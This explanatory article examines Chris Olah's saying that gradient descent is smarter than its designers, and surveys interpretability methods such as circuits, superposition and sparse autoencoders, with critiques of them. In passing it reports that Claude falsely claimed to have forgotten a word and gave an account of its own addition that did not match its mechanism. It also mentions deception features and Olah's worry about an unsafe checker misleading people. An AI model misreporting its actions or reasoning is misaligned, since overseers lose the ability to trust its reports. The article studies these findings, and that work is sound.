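# "Gradient descent is smarter than you": Chris Olah on humility in interpretability research

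## What Olah said and where the idea comes from

"Gradient descent is smarter than you" is the researcher Chris Olah's advice to people who study artificial neural networks. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains these networks. Olah's point is that training arrives at solutions people would not have thought of, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network works should look inside it before deciding what to look for. He put it this way in a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls him a co-founder of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. Before Anthropic, Olah worked at Google Brain and led the interpretability team at OpenAI.

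Fridman had asked Olah to describe the field. While explaining how it differs from neighbouring kinds of work, Olah offered the saying, with a "maybe" in front of it, as a description of how people in the field tend to think. He reasoned that researchers have to study these models only because they did not know how to write them. From this he drew "almost a kind of humility". Researchers will not guess what goes on inside a model before looking, and they should not assume they will find any particular thing. They should work "bottom up" and study whatever the model contains.

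### Weights, neurons, features and circuits

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph represented as a list of numbers, and passes it through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

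Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number called the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again. If w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss, each step replaces w with

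w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L(w), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. People choose the layout of the network (its architecture), the examples and the loss. They do not choose the method by which the finished network gets its answers.

Ordinary software has source code, which a compiler turns into a binary file that the machine can run. Olah (2023) pointed out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network never had any source code, since training goes directly from the goal to the finished weights. In the 2024 interview, he likened the weights to the binary and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. He described mechanistic interpretability as using the activations to help reverse engineer the weights. He did not include saliency maps, which highlight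 the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's classification. Such a map might show that the ears counted towards "dog" without showing how the network recognises an ear.

His standard example of an answer comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier of roughly 10,000 neurons that he studied on and off for about five years. One of its neurons responds to cars. Its strongest connections come from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and the weights make windows count towards "car" when they are above and wheels when they are below. The properties represented here (window, wheel, car) are called features. A circuit is a set of features, joined by weights, that together carry out a computation. In this circuit, a person can read a crude method for recognising a car directly from the weights.

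A feature can share neurons with other features. In *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced this vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the car feature into the next layer and found it spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

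### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the saying has four steps.

1. Nobody knows how to write by hand a program that classifies images or translates text as well as a trained network does.
2. Gradient descent has produced networks that do these things.
3. These networks therefore contain methods that people did not have, and nobody can list their parts in advance.
4. So research should not presuppose the parts. It should find out which ones exist and then study those.

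"Smarter" is an odd word for gradient descent, which only measures a slope and takes a step downhill. Olah explains that it "comes up with better solutions than us", which is a comparison of solutions rather than intelligence. "Better" here means a lower loss, and a model with a low loss can still behave very strangely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 lecture at Stanford, Joshua Batson showed an exchange from 29 February 2024 in which someone asked Anthropic's model Claude what the next day would be. Claude answered correctly, then denied that 2024 was a leap year, and then correctly gave 2028 as the next leap year after 2024. A sensible designer would not have written a system that answers this way, which is a reason to study what training produced.

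Olah also describes a more specific sense in which gradient descent may be "smarter". Researchers have long tried to design sparse networks, in which most connections and activations are zero. The idea seems principled, but his impression is that it has not worked very well. He thinks superposition may explain why. If an ordinary network is a much larger sparse network compressed into fewer neurons, then gradient descent has been searching the space of sparse networks all along, and more efficiently than the designers could. This conjecture depends on the superposition hypothesis, and Olah presents it only as a potential answer.

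Olah gave another example in a 2019 comment on an online forum. His team had found that a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form at one place in InceptionV1, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, somebody else had added new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Reasoning about what a good network should contain had again done worse, this time than human trial and error, with gradient descent training each version.

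The third step is the weak one. A person who can't write a whole program might still guess some of its parts, just as someone who could not begin to design a living cell might guess that it has an outer boundary. Olah's teams found plenty of things that people could have guessed. Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, as the kind of feature one might expect in advance. Neuroscientists already knew about the striped patterns called Gabor filters, which turn up in the first layer of image networks. They had also found neurons in people that respond to one celebrity's face, drawings and name alike, before Olah's group found similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Olah (2021) recalls in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* that he came to accept the comparison with brains because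 his group "kept finding things that were previously discovered by neuroscientists", which would be strange if nobody could guess what a network contains.

Other findings do support him. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond when one side of their patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. They puzzled the team at first. In retrospect they are simple, and useful for finding the edge of an object against a blurred background, but nobody had looked for them. Another surprise was that InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads with two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other until a later neuron accepts either, although a detector for any jumble of fur, eyes and snout could have been enough. The team also found cars represented among the dog detectors, where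 no one would have searched for them.

So the evidence supports a weaker premise than the one Olah states. Researchers can guess some parts of a network but not others, and nobody knows the proportions beforehand. This still supports much of his conclusion, because a researcher who searches only for guessed features will find the curve detectors, miss the high-low frequency detectors and have no way of telling that anything is missing. It does not show that guessing is useless, and Olah himself works from hypotheses about how networks represent things and defends doing so.

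Fridman responded to the saying by bringing up universality, the claim that the same features and circuits form in one network after another. If that is true, a catalogue made from one network supplies good guesses about the next, and researchers need less humility with each network they study. In 2020 the team described its evidence as anecdotal; it had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors recur in several image networks. CLIP then provided mixed evidence. Its early layers held much the same things as those of other image models, but Olah says in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, that its late layers held neurons "very different from anything we'd seen before", including one that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". A catalogue drawn from earlier image models would have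 been a poor guide to those late layers.

### Networks as living things

Olah's argument builds on a comparison he has used for years. He told Fridman that people grow neural networks rather than program them. The architecture is a scaffold that circuits grow on, and the training objective is the light they grow towards. People make the scaffold and the light, and the result is an "almost biological entity or organism". As he studied the neurons of InceptionV1 one by one, he felt like a biologist who had found a world of new proteins and was working out how they interact.

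Olah also compares gradient descent to evolution. He says some people find neural networks disappointing because they are just simple rules and a lot of engineering, and he imagines the same people complaining that evolution is boring. A few simple rules, run for long enough, gave rise to every ecosystem on Earth, and he sees gradient descent as generating structure in a similar way.

This picture favours looking first. An engineer can consult a machine's plans, but a frog has none, so people had to dissect one to learn how it was built. In his 2021 note, Olah compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists performing the first dissections, doing descriptive work while the organising principles are still missing, and calls the whole enterprise "alien biology". He adds that readers should take his analogies with a big grain of salt, and points to places where they fail. For example,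 evolution arrived at the symmetry of animal bodies on its own, whereas people built the corresponding symmetry into image networks by making them apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so researchers know about this symmetry before they look.

In another respect, the comparison understates the case for looking first, because observation is harder in biology. Olah told Fridman that he feels lucky compared with neuroscientists: he can record every neuron on any amount of data, knows the strength of every connection, and can switch a neuron off, see what happens and switch it back on. When observation is this easy, researchers have less need for a hypothesis to decide what to observe. But the analogy alone doesn't settle which method to use, because biologists test theories as well as dissect and catalogue, and a field modelled on biology could reasonably do both.

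In the Stanford lecture, Batson, who leads the circuits work on Anthropic's interpretability team, contrasted the "biology" in his title with a series of papers on the "physics" of language models, which treat a model as a dynamical system that changes during training. His team studies what training produces, as biologists study what evolution produces. He also used Olah's image of the scaffold, and added comparisons of the data to nutrients and the loss to the sun. Olah had made a similar distinction between the two sciences in 2021, saying that analogies to physics encourage people to zoom out, while analogies to biology encourage them to look closely at the details.

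In *Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk from August 2026, Batson (2026) says that the tools of physics can model a network before training, when its weights are random. After training, the same network resembles a biological system, full of accidents of its history and idiosyncrasies that reflect the world it "evolved" in. He concedes that there is still no strong theory of why data, model and training together produce the structures his team finds, and asks mathematicians to help develop one. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay from August 2025, had already described the idea that language models are grown and not engineered as a trope among the people who study them. The essay argues for adding a physicist's search for simple underlying principles to the biologist's approach. If researchers found such principles, they could predict some of a network's contents, which would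 further weaken the third step of Olah's argument.

### Earlier versions

The attitude predates the phrase. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), posted in November 2019 by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, set out what he took Olah to believe. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate and gave much of the credit to his colleagues. According to the post, Olah wanted a large share of machine learning researchers to study what models do, for instance by cataloguing the circuits that appear across networks, while most of the field was pursuing higher benchmark scores. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists for this work. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would grow crisper. Beyond that point, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien, so that a researcher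 who searched only for human concepts would do worse and worse.

In his 2019 post, Hubinger describes a hope that researchers would one day build networks deliberately, from an understanding of how they work. That hope reflects more confidence in human design than the later saying suggests. The story of the curvature neurons comes from the comments on the same post, where Olah was explaining how hard it is to beat trial and error.

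*Zoom In* followed in March 2020 and turned this attitude into a research programme. It proposed studying a network empirically, perhaps as biologists study an organism, and making claims about it that an experiment could refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The paper reported that many neurons "don't follow our a priori guesses", but that there is usually a simple explanation in the end. Olah and his co-authors had expected a mess, so they were wrong about how orderly the network was as well as about what it contained.

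In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism had landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do. Biologists, he said, would fight each other for the right to study it. He also applied the lesson to AI safety. He said he had so often turned out to be wrong that he was not very confident about what the safety problem is, and he thought that theorising about it a priori could easily lead people astray.

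In his 2023 talk, Olah was humble even about the field's basic terms. Asked what a feature is, he declined to define it as a property that humans can understand, because networks might have concepts that people lack. He would have liked to call a feature a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but admitted that he could not define that properly either. He also believed that networks are full of beautiful structure for anyone willing to look, but called this conviction "only perhaps semi-rational". The saying itself came the following year in an interview where he used it twice, the second time to explain why his team uses a method called a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of naming them beforehand.

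Others had said similar things. Biologists have a maxim that evolution is cleverer than you are, known as Orgel's second rule after the chemist Leslie Orgel. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy joked on Twitter in 2017 that gradient descent codes better than people do, as the blog post *Karpathy's tweet from 2017 about gradient descent* recalls. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", in a passage that Semafor quoted in July 2026. Olah mentions none of the three in the interview, and the similarity doesn't prove that he borrowed from any of them.

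Sutton's remark is the one that fits poorly with Olah's programme. Semafor takes its lesson to be that the great advances came when people stepped aside and let more powerful computers take over. Olah agrees that people should stop dictating the solution, but he wants them to study the one that training finds. That is worth attempting only if people can make sense of the solution's complexity. In 2020, Olah based his belief that they can on thousands of hours spent studying neurons, mostly in a single image classifier.

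## How to study a network without guessing in advance

Looking inside a network before deciding what to look for still takes a method. Olah's groups have worked through roughly the same steps with image models and with language models:

1. Choose the units to examine. They can be single neurons, or features that spread over many neurons.
2. Run a large number of inputs through the network and collect those that activate each unit, weakly as well as strongly.
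3. Describe what these inputs have in common.
4. Read how the units connect, either from the weights or by measuring how much one unit influences another.
5. Form a hypothesis about what the connected units compute.
6. Test it with an intervention: change an activation or a weight inside the network and check whether the output changes in the way the hypothesis predicts.

Researchers form hypotheses only after they have seen some of what the network contains. Weak activations matter because the strongest examples alone make a neuron look simpler than it is. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even the cleanest neurons in InceptionV1 look different at about 5% of their maximum activation. At that level, the image that activates a curve detector often doesn't contain the curve it normally responds to.

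### Fifteen neurons that nobody had predicted

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) applies most of these steps to fifteen neurons in InceptionV1. The neurons are all in one layer, about a third of the way through the network, and the researchers found them while cataloguing the early layers. "Frequency" here means how quickly brightness changes from one point to the next, so feathers have a high frequency and a clear sky has a low one.

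The team first generated an image for each neuron by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. Every image had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, even when the team tried to make the images varied. The team then collected the photographs that activated the neurons most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, even though no object ends there. This ruled out the obvious description, "boundary detector". Finally, the team drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and rotated them. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all angles.

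A neuron might come to prefer one angle by combining earlier neurons that already have a direction, or by arranging directionless ones in space. The weights showed that the detectors do the second. Most of their strong connections come from two groups of neurons in the layer before, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth areas. The fine-texture group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the smooth group does the reverse. All the detectors draw on the same two groups and differ only in the arrangement. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to the detectors help to find boundaries.

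These tests involved varying the images and reading the weights, but not switching the detectors off to see whether the network got worse at finding boundaries. They are therefore strong evidence of what the neurons respond to and how the network builds them, but weaker evidence of how much the network depends on those neurons.

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other image networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through. Mice have something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to design twenty very different images that should all activate a given neuron, did this for each neuron, and showed the images to the same mice. Many neurons divided their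 patch of the image in two. One part can contain any piece of a certain texture, while the other must contain a particular pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen press release that animals need such signals to separate an object from its background. These neurons only partly match InceptionV1's detectors, whose smooth side does not require a particular pattern.

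The mouse study also gives a second reason to look first. According to Ding and colleagues, earlier researchers had tested such neurons with striped patterns or familiar object categories, chosen based on strong assumptions about how the neurons would behave.

Olah guesses that features recur because ideas such as "line" and "dog" are the most economical way to describe the world, so different systems arrive at them. He calls this a wild hypothesis. Shared training data could also make features recur. He recalls that whenever his group searched CLIP and similar networks for neurons that respond to one person, Donald Trump was the only person who always had one, and Trump was heavily covered in the news at the time.

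### Why single neurons were not enough

Each high-low frequency detector has one function that a person can describe, but many neurons don't. In his Stanford lecture, Batson showed the texts that activate one neuron of a language model, including computer code, Chinese, mathematics and a mention of hemlock and Socrates. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The third step of the procedure fails for it because nobody can say what the inputs that activate it have in common. The fourth step also runs into trouble, because if two neurons each respond to three unrelated things, the weight between them could concern any of nine pairs.

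Olah explains polysemantic neurons with two hypotheses about how networks store features. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature corresponds to a direction. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which mark a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the further the point lies along it, the more of the feature is present. Olah's best-known example comes from networks that turn words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Networks could instead use an activation between one and two to represent one thing, and an activation between three and four to represent something unrelated. Olah says that every naturally trained network he has seen fits the linear picture, though he considers the question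 open for very small models.

A word embedding with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, and Olah doubts that Italy would be among the 500 most important concepts in English. Yet "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy" gives "pizza". Superposition would explain this. If features can use directions that are only nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each feature then slightly interferes with the others, so only a few can be present at once. Each neuron also takes part in many directions, which makes it look polysemantic. Even when a neuron seems to respond to a single feature, its weak activations may be traces of others. Olah says that polysemantic neurons are an observation, while superposition is a hypothesis that would explain them, and one that other researchers have questioned.

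### Letting a dictionary show what is there

If superposition is right, researchers should examine directions instead of neurons, and they first have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. Let x be the activations of that layer at one token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder rebuilds x as a sum of features:

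x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the amount of that feature present, which is zero or more, and b is a constant. Gradient descent adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the amounts, to lower the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature in use, so training leaves most features at zero. λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could combine thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything.

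The largest dictionary had room for 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The team also checked whether the features just matched individual neurons. In a sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. When Fridman remarked on this, Olah repeated his saying and gave the programming language PHP as an example. A researcher who assumed that the model has a PHP feature could look for it with a probe, by labeling texts with and without PHP and training a simple classifier to distinguish them using the model's activations. The probe may well succeed, but it tests only for PHP. Olah's team trains the dictionary first and then examines the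 features in it, which may include PHP and others that nobody would have thought to label.

Olah's humility here means using gradient descent to search for features, since it also trains the autoencoder. Batson says the team spent a few months on cleverer ways to learn a dictionary before finding that a plain autoencoder on a larger scale worked better. The method still assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time, which Batson calls "maybe a slightly better guess" than hoping single neurons make sense. Olah defends working this way even if the assumptions prove wrong, pointing out that people who believed heat was a substance flowing between objects still developed working engines.

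One feature shows how the steps apply to a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues saw it respond to a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. It responded to the same slip in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general detector for typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, and the team described it as a feature for errors in code. When they then forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on the faulty program, Claude gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.

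The team valued the dictionary most for the features they could not have predicted. When Claude was asked to forget a word, it said it had, although a model of this kind cannot do that. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the team increased the feature's activation, Claude revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it. Templeton and colleagues also recall a dispute over a network that played the board game Othello. Researchers had assumed that the network tracked black and white pieces, but it tracked the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

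People still have to interpret the features in the dictionary, though, and nobody can examine all 34 million. The team mostly searched with prompts on topics it cared about, such as deception or faulty code, and looked at which features responded. So the team's expectations, which had no part in training the dictionary, still influenced which features it examined.

Olah's colleagues also have Claude label features. Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the labels are often true but too general to capture the specific thing a feature responds to. He has two deeper reservations. He wants people to understand neural networks, and compares himself to mathematicians who won't accept a computer's proof. He also worries that if powerful AI systems one day check others for safety, an unsafe checker could mislead the people relying on it. He did not think this was a big concern in 2024, and admitted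 that he might be rationalising a matter of taste.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A dictionary of one layer shows which features are present but not how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Batson and his colleagues, with Jack Lindsey as first author, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper behind Batson's lecture of the same name. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by building a substitute in which 30 million sparse features, spread over all the layers, replace its neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the features that influenced each other in producing the next word. Because these graphs describe the substitute, they used them to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing activations in Claude itself.

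In one prompt, researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude added a line that ended in "starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise, because a language model produces one token at a time. They thought that features for the rhyme and the subject would together make "rabbit" likely only when Claude reached the end of the line.

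The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and Claude rewrote the line to end in "habit". To test whether the line break was special, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the planned word, promoting comparisons such as "like a". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Claude ended the line with it in 70% of cases.

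That 70% shows that an inserted plan can steer a line, but not how often Claude plans by itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied, and could not tell whether its tool had missed them in the rest or Claude had improvised.

Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes other language models with planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports models that do little planning at the start of the second line and retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they near the end. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four small open models and found no plan at the line break. Jacopin replaced all the activations there with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at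 baseline. Improvisation, the guess that proved wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku, fits these small models better. Researchers can therefore be misled if they expect one model to use the methods they found in another.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In this path, features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a feature for "a sum near 92". The other path determines the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for "ends in 5". Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

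When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anyone who took that explanation as a hypothesis would have looked for the carried 1 in the network.

The inputs that activate the last-digit feature included tables of astronomical measurements and references in scientific papers, which a researcher studying arithmetic would be unlikely to think of testing. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. Claude uses the same 6-plus-9 feature to get the final 5. When the team swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

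Batson and his colleagues acknowledge that the poem and the sum are examples of success. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. When a graph worked, a trained person could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes, although testing it took longer.

### Which findings were surprises

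Gabor filters, curve detectors and neurons for particular people were foreseeable because neuroscience had precedents for them. Templeton and colleagues say their features for deception, flattery and power-seeking should not surprise anyone, since the text Claude learned from includes many examples of betrayal and flattery. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas before answering "Austin", which was also foreseeable, since a person would likewise think of Texas first.

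There is a better case for calling the high-low frequency detectors a surprise, because five years after Olah's group described them, Ding and colleagues still presented the two-part response in mice as new to neuroscience. The rhyme at the line break is the clearest surprise, because the researchers reported that they had started with the opposite hypothesis. Claude's method of addition falls in between, because people also memorise the sums of single digits, but the standard method doesn't include a separate, parallel estimate.

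Whether the other findings were surprising depends on what the researchers remember expecting. Batson and his colleagues did not register predictions beforehand, and they call their judgment subjective. They also argue that guessing the outline of a mechanism is not enough, because a testable hypothesis needs the details. Someone could have predicted the step through Texas and still missed the direct link from Dallas to Austin that operates at the same time.

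## How observation misleads, and how to check it

Researchers who put off guessing what a network contains still have to choose a tool, and the tool limits what they can find. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of a few directions because it is trained only to do that. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used one to test the theory that a small language model was using superposition, but they had designed it around that theory. They explained in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they gave the autoencoder more features than the model had neurons because they believed the model was using superposition.

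### Assumptions built into the tool

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what several types of autoencoder can and cannot detect. In the basic type, the amount of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ and cᵢ come from training. The feature is active only when wᵢ · x + cᵢ is above zero, which means that the activations x lie on one side of a flat boundary. This works for a concept that a model represents by going far enough in one direction. It fails for a concept that occupies a middle band with other things on either side, because one flat boundary can't enclose a band. Another type, called TopK, keeps the k strongest features for every input and sets the rest to zero. Its features compete, which makes their boundaries more flexible, but k is the same for every concept. Some concepts, such as truth, seem to need a single direction,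 while the days of the week form a circle in a plane.

On artificial data and on activations from real models, Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed the concepts that violated their assumptions. The team then designed SpaDE, a new type that allows for both difficulties, and it found concepts that the others had missed. Researchers can therefore check a catalogue of features by using more than one type of autoencoder. If the catalogue changes, part of it reflects the tool. SpaDE has assumptions of its own, and *Projecting Assumptions* gives no reason to expect a universal autoencoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines a more basic issue, the definition of a concept. Standard autoencoders treat a concept as a direction, but a method could also treat it as a set of points in the activation space, which would change what it means to find one.

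On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah himself raised the objection that it may be dangerous to invest in the linear representation hypothesis when nobody knows whether it is true. He answered that there is a virtue in taking a hypothesis seriously and pushing it as far as it will go. He linked this to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work within a framework until it stops working. His colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist, had compared the hypothesis to caloric, an imaginary substance once used to explain heat. Olah pointed out that it is very hard to design an experiment that disproves caloric. He also sees a use for people who are "almost irrationally dedicated" to one hypothesis, provided that others are pushing different ones, because if the hypothesis fails, everyone at least knows that somebody tried hard.

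This is a good defence of a working hypothesis, but it fits poorly with Olah's claim about fifteen minutes later that with dictionaries "we're not making assumptions about what's there". Both can be true only if "what's there" means which features exist. His team doesn't assume that there is a PHP feature, for example, but it does assume that every feature is a direction and that few features are active at once.

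Caloric also illustrates the danger of stretching a hypothesis to fit new findings, which makes it harder to refute. Olah mentioned recent work on features that spread over several directions, and said that these still seemed linear to him. People who use the linear hypothesis should therefore say beforehand what would count against it. Olah gave one example of such evidence, a neuron that means unrelated things at different levels of activation.

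Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, produced something close to that in ordinary language models. He used gradient descent to find a direction that, when added to a model's activations, steered it towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was writing negative responses. He also found two directions that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third. A defender of linearity can object that Hewitt constructed these directions and that the model may never use them itself. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined a "natural" direction well enough to exclude his, though he accepts that some directions may behave linearly. His results don't disprove features such as Claude's "rabbit", but they show that an intervention at one strength doesn't reliably show what the same direction does at another. Researchers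 can check this by varying the strength.

### Patterns in untrained networks

Olah counts the success of sparse autoencoders as evidence for the theory behind them. He told Fridman that interpretable features "start to just fall out" and called this "some non-trivial validation" of linear representations and superposition. This inference requires a comparison with an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the finished models and on the same models before any training. They also used copies in which they had replaced either all the weights, or all the weights except the embeddings, with random numbers of a similar size. Embeddings are the lists of numbers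 that represent each token. As a control, they gave a finished model a new random list each time a token appeared, so that no token was represented consistently.

The team then took 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them automatically. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in passages had activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomised one.

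Random weights can do this well because text already has structure. A token enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random weights scramble it in the same way every time, so a feature can still respond to one particular word. Heap and colleagues left open whether random networks merely preserve the structure or also amplify it. They did measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the spread is

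H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models the features stayed simple.

A high score therefore means that a feature is easy to describe, but the feature may not come from training. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, but they recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised network and measuring how abstract the features are. Claude's feature for errors in code would probably do well on both checks, since it was not tied to one word or one programming language. Changing the feature also changed Claude's output in a way that made sense, which cannot happen in a random network because its output never makes sense.

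Interventions can mislead too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers fully understand. The chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors does a small, general job that one game happens to depend on, so a neuroscientist who called one a *Donkey Kong* transistor would be wrong. Their other analyses also found real patterns that explained little about how the chip processes information.

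If a behaviour disappears when someone breaks a part, that is weak evidence of the part's function. Correctly predicting a specific new result of an intervention is much stronger evidence. When Batson's team swapped one last-digit feature for another, Claude changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as the proposed mechanism required. Interpretability researchers can also follow Jonas and Kording by testing their own methods on a network whose algorithm they already know.

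### The car among the dogs

A real pattern in a trained network can still lead to the wrong conclusion, as seems to have happened with the field's best-known example of superposition. In 2019, Olah and Nick Cammarata found the circuit in which InceptionV1's car feature seems to spread over dog neurons in the next layer, and *Zoom In* presented it as superposition. Olah later suggested to Fridman that the network might have had little processing left to do on cars at that point, and was storing the information away.

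But storing a car in dog detectors is useful only if a later layer retrieves it. Some later neurons should therefore have weights that pick out this combination of dog detectors and distinguish it from an actual dog. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata wrote that "nothing reads that combination". He now considers the connections ordinary generalisation and composition. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example that fits the pattern.

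There was already reason for suspicion in 2020, because a claim about neural networks in general rested on a single circuit and depended on a later step, reading the car back out, that the example didn't include. *Zoom In* had followed the car for only one layer, far enough to find something strange but not to explain it. Researchers can guard against this by looking for more cases and by following a feature forward to whatever uses it.

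### A folded network or clean neurons

Olah's case for superposition draws on compressed sensing as well as the car example. Compressed sensing is a mathematical result showing that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most of the entries in the long list are zero. Olah suggests that networks exploit this in their calculations as well as in their features. In the strongest version of the idea, gradient descent has folded a larger sparse network, the "upstairs model", into a dense one that runs efficiently on graphics chips. Researchers can observe only the neurons of the dense network, and have to unfold it to recover the larger one.

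Cammarata shares Olah's respect for training but reaches the opposite conclusion about what it produced. He thinks a network's own neurons are the parts to study, and that "what the neuron learns should be trusted", including how often and how strongly it activates. He says he used to mostly not believe this. If he is right, a dictionary replaces the network with a second model that nobody set out to understand. But if Olah is right, reading the neurons directly is like reading a compressed file as plain text. Both views are consistent with the saying "gradient descent is smarter than you", so it can't settle the disagreement.

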